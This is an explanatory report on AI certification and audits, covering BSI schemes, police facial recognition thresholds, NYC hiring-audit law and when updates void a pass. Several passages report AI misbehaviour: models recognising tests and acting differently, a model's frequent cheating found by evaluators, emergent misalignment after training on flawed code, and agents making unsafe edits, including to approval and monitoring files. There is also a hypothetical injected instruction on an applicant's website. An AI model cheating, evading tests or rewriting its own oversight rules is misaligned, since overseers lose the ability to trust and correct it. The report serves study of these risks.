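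SOC 2 produces a report with an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. Customers can usually read the report under a confidentiality agreement, and a Type 2 report lists the accountant's tests and the failures found, which makes it more informative than the chatbot's certificate of conformity. The housing office also needs the SOC 2 report because the chatbot has access to tenancy records. But the report will show whether only authorised staff can switch off the content filter, not whether the filter catches wrong advice about eviction. Even "processing integrity", which concerns complete and accurate processing, depends on what the company has promised its customers, so the accountant has little to check if the company never promised correct legal information.

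### The British Standards Institution's three schemes

On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three assessment schemes for AI products, alongside its existing certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each involves. The table also includes the two management assessments for comparison.

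| Assessment | What the assessor examines | What the customer receives | Does it show how the system behaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | Certificate | No |
| SOC 2 | Controls over data and systems | Accountant's report | No |
| BSI, biometric systems | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data | Preparation for a formal EU assessment, for now | In part |
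| BSI, language-model applications | The finished application's answers | Test results, strengths and areas for improvement | Yes, under the test conditions |
| BSI, risk management | How the maker controls one product's risks | Certificate, technical report and BSI Mark of Trust | Only indirectly |

The scheme for language-model applications comes closest to what the housing official needs. BSI tests the finished product, including the customer's data, instructions and filters, and can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts. If the maker let BSI test version 3.0 on questions in Turkish and Arabic, with the tenancy records connected, the official would have good evidence about her purchase.

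The risk management scheme is for products that are not legally required to have an outside assessment. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to a particular product, but the assessor looks at how well the maker identifies and controls risks. Biometric Update mentions a certificate and a Mark of Trust for this scheme but not for the performance test. A supplier that wants a logo for its tender documents therefore has a reason to choose this scheme, even though it provides less information about the chatbot's answers. A buyer that asks for "independent certification" in a tender would favour suppliers that made this choice.

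The biometric scheme follows the EU AI Act's procedure for notified bodies, but BSI had not yet received that status when it launched the scheme as a pilot, so a positive result cannot yet serve as the formal certificate. Its German competitor DEKRA had been accredited in March to assess the same systems but had not announced its designation as a notified body either. Biometric Update advises buyers to ask what an assessor examined, against which requirements, who did the work and what the certificate will count for.

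### Police facial recognition and the match setting

Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the user sets the score at which the software reports a match. A low setting finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also produces more false matches. A test result for one setting can be quite wrong for another.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in a study published in 2023. At a match threshold of 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the system recognised 89% of listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. NPL found no statistically significant differences in false matches between ethnic groups at that threshold. At 0.58 and 0.56, the system produced significantly more false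 matches for Black people. Police forces and ministers have cited the study as evidence that the technology is fair, but this is true only if officers keep the threshold at 0.6 or higher.

In December 2025, NPL published test results for a different system, which police use to search for a suspect's picture in the Police National Database. At one of the lower settings, false matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

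The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024. The leaders had ordered forces to use a higher setting, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Although they had an accurate laboratory finding of the bias, the leaders reversed the order a month later because forces complained about losing leads.

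A certificate for "fair facial recognition" would not have prevented this, because the forces could have lowered the setting and kept the certificate. A contract or a binding police policy could have fixed the minimum setting and required someone to sign off on any change. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm and says that independent tests found no statistically significant bias in it, though this finding will also hold only for the settings tested.

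### Evolv's weapon scanners in schools

The American company Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to find weapons, and more than 800 schools have used them. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making deceptive claims. According to the FTC, the company had advertised that its scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, were more accurate than metal detectors, and needed up to 70% less labour.

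In October 2022, a school's scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which a student then used in a stabbing. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity to catch knives, and false alarms reportedly reached 50%. If this means that half of those who enter set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to search 500 of them every morning. As with facial recognition, the claims that the scanner finds weapons and that it ignores harmless items could each be true at some setting, but the school needed both to be true at the same setting.

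In 2021, a centre at the University of Southern Mississippi that studies security at sports events had already evaluated the scanner. The BBC reported in 2022 that the scanner had missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%), and that the published version of the report left this out, so buyers who read that version did not see the result. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 63%, but even a 22% miss rate would have mattered to a school.

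Evolv settled without admitting the FTC's allegations and said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether the scanners were useful. The settlement bans unsupported claims about what the scanners can detect. It also allowed certain schools to cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but this option came more than a year after they had bought the scanners.

### Buyers who cannot test for themselves

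The best defence of certificates in purchasing is that most buyers would otherwise have only the seller's word, and an independent test of even one version of a product is better evidence than that. School districts and housing offices don't have the specialist laboratories or AI engineers to test products themselves. In a survey that BSI cites, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. BSI's own research found that only 28% knew which data their AI models had used. However, BSI sells such validation, and the survey shows that business leaders want reassurance, not that certificates are accurate.

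The defence is weaker for failures that happen often, because a buyer can find them with little effort. If a scanner misses large knives 42% of the time, five walk-throughs with a knife have a 93% chance of exposing at least one miss (1 − 0.58⁵). A district could have asked the local police to try this before signing. The 60 conversations in Turkish and Arabic would take a few interpreters and perhaps a week.

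Most buyers cannot measure rare failures or differences between groups. Police cannot measure an error that affects one passer-by in 6,000 themselves, so they need a laboratory like NPL. Testing is also expensive, so it makes sense for buyers to share tests. GSA could run its automated assessments once for many agencies, with help from the federal testers under their agreement on procurement. An agency that used different instructions or filters, however, would need to know which ones GSA had tested.

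Small buyers can share the work of reading test reports as well as the testing itself. A central purchasing office could employ a few people to read the full reports and tell each town which findings apply to its planned use. A town's housing official would then receive a short answer, such as "tested in English only, so try it in Turkish first", which would take no longer to read than a certificate.

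## How required audits change the behaviour of companies and auditors

A central purchasing office can pass on only what an auditor has written, and the auditor usually works for the seller. If a law requires the audit, the company may care more about having the report than about its findings. Critics call this checkbox compliance, which means meeting the form of a requirement without serving its purpose. A cheap audit can still serve that purpose if it reveals a fault that the company then repairs. The best evidence on whether checkbox compliance occurs comes from New York City, where employers have had to publish audits of their hiring software since July 2023.

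### New York's Local Law 144

Suppose the maker of the tenants' chatbot also sells an employer in New York software that ranks job applicants. Under Local Law 144, the employer may use it only if an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and applicants have received certain notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). The law was meant to let applicants avoid employers with biased tools and to lead employers to choose fairer ones.

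The auditor compares how the tool treats groups defined by sex, race and combinations of the two. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The "impact ratio" for women is their rate divided by that of the most selected group, 40% / 50% = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

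Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not include it or any other pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that number. According to The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance confirms that employers do not have to act on the result.

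The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

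For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

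These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The study lists seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
- It notifies applicants by e-mail or post.
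- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are lawful and others are not, but an outsider can't tell which applies. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, though some may have been wrong. The co-founder of an audit firm told the Wall Street Journal that many employers exempt themselves because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). But the law can cover a tool that doesn't entirely replace a human.

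One employer replied that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law therefore changed some employers' behaviour, but it is unclear whether applicants benefited, because nobody has to publish an audit of human recruiters.

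### Why a company might hide an audit it has paid for

Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, hiring tools on the market breach the four-fifths rule, which requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below that threshold. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, and did not respond to the researchers. *Null Compliance* treats this evidence as consistent with selective publication but not proof of it.

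Employers have a strong incentive to hide a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that amount, its expected cost is about $11,000. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth far more. New York State strengthened this incentive in December 2025, when it wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent.

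Legislators could protect employers from liability for results they publish. That would encourage publication, but it might also deprive applicants of a remedy against a biased tool, as in the dispute over immunity in California's SB 813. A fix with fewer drawbacks would be to require every employer to register an audit with the city when it hires the auditor, so that the city would have a record of audits that were never published.

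### Random scores and missing applicants

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios. The earlier reports averaged about 30 each, so even if only 2.3% of ratios were low, about half the reports would contain one if the low ratios were spread at random. Many companies have therefore published at least some unflattering numbers.

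Other audits were close to worthless. The law allows auditors to use "test data" if an employer has too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. About half of every group then scores above the median, so with a large enough sample all the impact ratios are close to 1. Such an audit can't detect bias in the hiring software because it doesn't use the software's scores.

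Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Suppose the example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If the tool selected all 50 women instead, the women's rate would be 60%, higher than the men's.

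Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever the audits included enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This case is unlikely because it assumes that all the missing people belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing people resembled the other applicants in sex and race, the share fell to 28%.

An employer can also publish an audit based on data pooled from several users of the same tool, even if little or none of that data comes from its own hiring. Auditors may leave out some periods if they disclose this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

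Some auditors and companies presented these limited findings as certification. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even where it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it declared a failure. A software vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. The law has no pass mark, so an applicant who reads "passed" is relying on a standard the auditor chose.

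A market has also grown for audits that meet only the legal minimum. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their audit firm, Eticas, adapted its broader method for finding bias into software for the tests that Local Law 144 requires. Cheaper audits help small employers comply, and the firm openly discusses the law's limitations. But an employer that buys only this software learns little about bias against older or disabled applicants, because the required tests do not cover them.

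The random scores show that checkbox compliance occurs, but they don't show how common it is, because most of the reports used real applicants' data. An employer can follow the rules in good faith and still publish an audit that gives applicants very little information, and in those cases the rules are mainly at fault.

### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and has relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

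The department had received two complaints in two years, which is weak evidence about how employers behaved because applicants usually can't see which tool ranked them. Complaining was also difficult, as nine of the 12 test calls made by the Comptroller's staff were misrouted. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post). An employer with missing or faulty documents therefore faced little risk even if officials looked at them.

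Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would probably gain customers from stricter enforcement.

The department has become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a survey by the law firm WilmerHale dated 26 November, describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450 and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming the technology they used. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces and lists a $131.5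 million settlement with DoorDash, but no case about a missing bias audit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of none in 2025 either. The new staff could change the incentives quickly by checking a sample of large employers each year, even without a complaint.

### Auditors who want to be let back in

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, this means someone who has had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, does not work for the employer or vendor, and has no financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

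An audit firm can meet this definition and still get a third of its income from one client. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI produced 56% of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so an employer that disliked one firm's approach could easily find another. Milad Pira, an academic in California, suggested a better test of independence to the television station KERO, which is whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences. California's new rules bar auditors from auditing systems they helped design and from joining an audited company for 12 months. These rules remove some of those consequences, but an auditor who tells the truth can still lose the client.

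For the most advanced AI models, future access can matter more to evaluators than the fee, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies "to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). She wondered what they were leaving out of their reports.

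Her account is second-hand and gives no example of a suppressed finding, but the contracts do give companies some control. METR, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval for its text on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still reported the model's frequent cheating. An evaluator with a strong reputation and other sources of income can risk reporting such findings more easily than a new firm that needs a second contract.

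In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards to protect independent evaluators. They want companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each company give several groups of evaluators the same access as its own safety staff. If a company then excluded one critic, the others could still speak, but the company would have to trust more outsiders with its secrets.

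### Does a legal duty encourage minimum effort?

Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, conclude in guidelines for policymakers that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to meet a legal requirement. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes in a company. Bauer-Kahan also fears performative testing but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it.

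The two views can be reconciled. New York's employers often did only what the city required, which was little. If the city had required real applicants' data and a central archive of reports, employers doing the minimum would still have produced better audits. But a detailed rule can't make a company look for problems that the rule's drafters did not foresee, and O'Shaughnessy is right that this takes cooperation.

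Compulsory audits can't be compared directly with voluntary ones, because companies that volunteer are more likely to want to know about their faults or to expect a good result. A legal duty adds companies that would not have volunteered. Their audits will probably be less thorough on average, but may be the only ones they ever have. Whether the duty improves safety depends on how many serious faults those audits find and how many the companies then fix. Nobody has measured this for Local Law 144.

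### Ratings, diesel cars and breast implants

Each of three well-known failures in other industries shows a different way in which an outside check can go wrong.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage-backed bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that the sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted, and warned that the same could happen with AI audits. Shopping distorts the result even if every agency is honest, much as repeated attempts do in China's test. If three auditors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a system, a company that publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of a pass. Agencies also have a reason to become more lenient if they notice that lenient agencies win the contracts.

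A product can pass an accurate test by behaving differently while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had noticed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. An AI model may recognise a test even if nobody intended it to, and a company could also deliberately give testers a more cautious version. Auditors of a public chatbot can reduce the second risk by testing through ordinary customer accounts that the company does not know are theirs, but they cannot do this with an unreleased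 model.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier acting as the notified body, had approved PIP's quality management system and inspected its factory, but did not test the implants. It announced its visits in advance, and staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or examine devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years.

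The PIP case is the closest parallel to current AI rules, because an audit of internal controls, as under SB 813, does not have to include any test of the model. Adding a few unannounced tests would cost little.

### Remedies and their costs

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, which then pays the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. An evaluator could then report bad results without losing its fee. But if the company still chooses the evaluator, it can choose a lenient one, and if it controls access to the model, it can refuse to let a critical evaluator return. Someone would also have to decide how much each company pays and what an audit should cost, which the companies now settle by bargaining.

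Assigning auditors to companies prevents them from shopping for a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the test group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much assignment would achieve alone.

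Auditing an AI company would be harder than measuring pollution from a chimney. A randomly assigned firm might be good at testing for bias but know nothing about biological weapons, and the few firms with the necessary skills may already work with the company in other ways. Companies would also resist being assigned an auditor. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain bonds, but Congress replaced this with a study that could lead to action later, and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not adopt such a system. A regulator could limit these problems by letting a company reject one name from a short list of qualified auditors.

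*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This non-profit body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, which could benefit if auditing grows. But the recommendations are more credible because they would also restrict these organisations.

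The Comptroller's review in New York is modest evidence that an oversight body would help, because this second check found at least 17 problems where the city had found one. But an oversight body would need staff at least as skilled as the auditors, and such people are already scarce. If it set its standards too early, it could also make outdated tests compulsory and keep out new firms with better tests.

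Siegel-Singh's other suggestion, that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their quality, costs less. New York could do part of this by keeping every audit in a public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. They found that some companies or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Full publication is harder for the most advanced models because a report on how a model's safeguards failed could help attackers.

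### Illinois from 2028 and the White House accord

Illinois's new law avoids New York's problem of null compliance. From 2028, it requires annual audits of developers that meet measurable thresholds, so outsiders can work out fairly reliably which companies are covered and notice if an audit is missing. The auditor must examine whether the company followed its own safety plan.

According to two founders of an AI assurance company writing in The Korea Times, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show competence, and have experience with technical experts in the safety of advanced models. The developer may not hire an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest. The law does not provide for a licence, a register or a body that can discipline bad auditors.

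The founders describe two groups that might do the audits. Large accounting firms know how to compare a company's conduct with a written plan but would need to add technical knowledge to their methods. Specialised laboratories know how to test models, but many have research relationships with the developers, which the founders think the law forbids for auditors. That reading may be too strict, because joint research does not always involve money. The founders would profit from a new auditing profession, but their description of the gap is fair. They consider the gap normal for a young industry, and note that American securities laws of the 1930s set rules for auditors instead of requiring direct tests of companies.

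The developer can apparently choose its auditor freely within these limits, so it could look for a lenient one. It also writes the plan that the auditor checks. A promise that a safety committee will review every model is easy to keep and easy to verify from the minutes. It is harder to keep or verify a promise not to release a model that can help someone make a known biological weapon. Annual audits could therefore push companies towards plans full of procedural steps, such as meetings and signatures, and even an honest auditor would report full compliance with them.

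Illinois has about a year to reduce these risks. It could require developers to register each auditor they approach, keep the same auditor for several years unless the state approves a change, and allow some direct tests of the models. It could also accept only auditors designated by California, but California does not have to publish its criteria until 1 January 2028, which would leave almost no time to designate anyone before the audits begin.

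The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less force because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it, and the Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that dislikes an auditor's findings could probably hire a different auditor next time without legal penalty. But if a signatory advertised an audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue the company for deception, as it pursued Evolv over its weapon scanners.

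By O'Shaughnessy's argument, companies may cooperate more willingly with a voluntary audit. That advantage is uncertain here because the six companies signed the accord after a summer of serious incidents and under political pressure. They could easily make the accord more credible by agreeing in advance to name their auditors, give them the final say over a public summary, and explain any change of auditor. Otherwise, if all six announce clean audits, the public will not know whether the auditors found no serious problems or the companies withheld the bad reports.

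## How long a pass remains true after the system changes

Even an honest audit goes out of date. The laboratory tested version 2.1 of the tenants' chatbot in March. If the company releases an update every week, about 156 newer versions will appear before the three-year certificate expires. Some will behave differently from version 2.1, but the housing official will still have the same certificate in her file.

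### What can change after the test

| What changes | Example with the tenants' chatbot | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The company trains the model on new leases, or its supplier replaces the model | The supplier, and the company if the supplier tells it |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | A new limit of 50 words per reply squeezes out the warnings | The company |
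| Tools | The chatbot gains access to tenancy records | The company and the city |
| Safety filters | The company loosens a filter after complaints about blocked replies | The company |
| Users | After a rent rise, most questions are about eviction | The city, if anyone reads the conversations |
| Attackers' knowledge | Someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the chatbot | Anyone who sees the post |

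A system's users and attackers can change while its version stays the same. A rule that requires a retest after every update would miss a jailbreak published the day after the test, even though that jailbreak could do more harm than a year of updates.

### New tools and new training

Changing a system's tools can alter its behaviour even if the model stays the same. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a series of office tasks, such as editing procedures and access lists. The early requests were harmless, but a later one was dangerous, such as an edit that weakened an approval rule. The researchers counted a failure only if the agent put the file into the unsafe state.

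The researchers then moved some of the models into a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, permissions and memory. GPT-5.3 Codex made 23.1% of the unsafe edits it was asked to make in the researchers' simple harness, but 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex harness. It also almost stopped making harmless edits in the Codex harness, and a combined score for useful and safe work fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. A laboratory that looked only at unsafe edits in the Codex harness could have certified the model as safe. A customer who then moved it into the simpler harness would have had a far more useful assistant that made about six times as many unsafe edits.

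Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate rose from 20.5% to 24.4% when the researchers moved it into Anthropic's Claude Code. That is about six more failures in 156 attempts, which could be chance, especially as they ran each scenario only once. The effect of the same kind of change can thus vary greatly between models, and a developer has to test a model to find out how much it matters.

Further training on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers had selected these questions, so the 20% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The retrained model still refused most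 openly harmful requests, so a retest made up only of such requests could have missed much of the change.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has three conditions:

- the change happens after the system has gone on sale or into use;
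- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and sales material, so a provider can change it by issuing a new brochure, without changing the code.

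Deciding whether a change affects compliance is harder, because the provider may have to repeat much of the assessment to find out. The Act's preamble is stricter than the definition. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" compliance. A preamble can guide a court but doesn't create duties of its own, so a provider could argue that it needs a new assessment only if the change actually affects compliance.

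The definition also covers only changes "to an AI system". New kinds of user and newly published jailbreaks don't count, even if they make the system less safe. The provider must detect these through post-market monitoring, by collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use. The presumption about representative data, which the AI Act Service Desk sets out in Article 42, has a similar weakness because it depends on the intended setting. If German recruitment software starts to receive mostly applications from abroad, its data may no longer resemble the applicants, even though the intended setting hasn't changed.

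Providers can avoid a new assessment of a system that keeps learning after sale by planning its changes in advance. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them beforehand and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed them. But a provider can easily plan an update without knowing what it will do. A provider that writes "we will retrain the model every month" has planned the retraining but set no limit on how much worse the results may get for any group of applicants.

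*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, points out that providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but leaves room for later updates. For most Annex III uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider checks whether it leaves too much room.

### Three updates to the recruitment software

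Suppose the maker of the recruitment software has assessed it for ranking applicants for shop jobs, and then makes one of three changes.

**A new system prompt** probably doesn't affect compliance if it only adds an instruction to write shorter summaries. An instruction to prefer applicants without employment gaps, however, could lower the rankings of women who took time off to raise children. That could affect compliance with the requirements on bias and accuracy, and the change would then be substantial unless the provider had planned for it. Either instruction might be a single sentence long. CERRE sensibly lists revised prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes regulators should consider, but a prompt can also cause harm without adding capabilities.

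**Web access.** The software can now look up applicants online, so it uses information that the provider never tested it on. An applicant could also hide an instruction on her website to rank her first. The software's purpose is still to rank applicants for shop jobs, but web access creates new risks to accuracy and cybersecurity. This is the clearest of the three cases, and the provider should assume that the software needs a new assessment unless the first one covered web access.

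Suppose the provider retrains the model on the past year's applications, and 70% of applicants are men. The old version wrongly rejected 5% of men and 5% of women. The new version wrongly rejects 4% of men and 7% of women. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 4.9% (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7), even though the result for women is worse. A provider that checked only overall accuracy would call this routine maintenance. If the first assessment had set an error limit for each group, the provider would know that the update had exceeded the limit for women.

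In a new assessment, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites. But it is hard to tell which aspects of a language model a modification has left unaffected. Few people, for example, would have retested GPT-4o's general behaviour after training it on code.

Employers can also change the system. If an employer adds a feature that scores video interviews, it probably makes a substantial modification and becomes the provider, with a provider's duties. CERRE found no direct duty in the Act for the employer to tell the original maker about the change. It is less clear what happens if the employer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the maker supplied, which changes who gets interviews but not the code or the model.

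### Small updates that add up

Updates that are each too small to matter can add up to a significant change. If every weekly update raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate will have risen by 5.2 points after 52 weeks. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. For this to work, the provider has to compare the current version with the one it originally assessed rather than with the previous week's.

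CERRE otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that companies don't avoid improvements for fear of new paperwork. The corporate supporters of its series, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, would benefit from a narrow reading. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that would lose its certificate by repairing a fault right away may not repair it.

A system's pass can also become outdated when another system that feeds it changes. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates how risky an operation is, and two others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set alarms on the ward. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. Its maker had planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other programs now receive estimates unlike those in their own tests, and the alarms may work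 less well even though nobody changed them. Draft European Union guidelines would treat linked systems as one when deciding whether they are high-risk, but would not necessarily settle which company has to retest the combination.

AI agents can change the rules they work under. In many of the failures that Bisconti and colleagues recorded, an agent edited files containing approval steps or monitoring rules. They argue that when a system rewrites its own constraints, the change may count as a substantial modification. That reading is plausible, but a provider can hardly carry out a new assessment after a change it hasn't noticed. It would do better to keep such files where the agent can't edit them.

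As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidance on where the line lies.

### Changing a general-purpose model

General-purpose models don't go through a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a modified one with. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

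The model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of which is 3 × 10²⁴. Training it on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10⁶), roughly 800,000 times less. Yet a data set of that size was enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour. Companies that practically build a new model will meet the compute threshold, but nearly everyone who weakens a model's safety training will fall below it. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still assess the change in risk directly.

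According to CERRE, companies that modify a model purely for internal use are generally exempt, unless the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, the process affects people's rights, or the model has systemic risk.

### How the US clears medical AI

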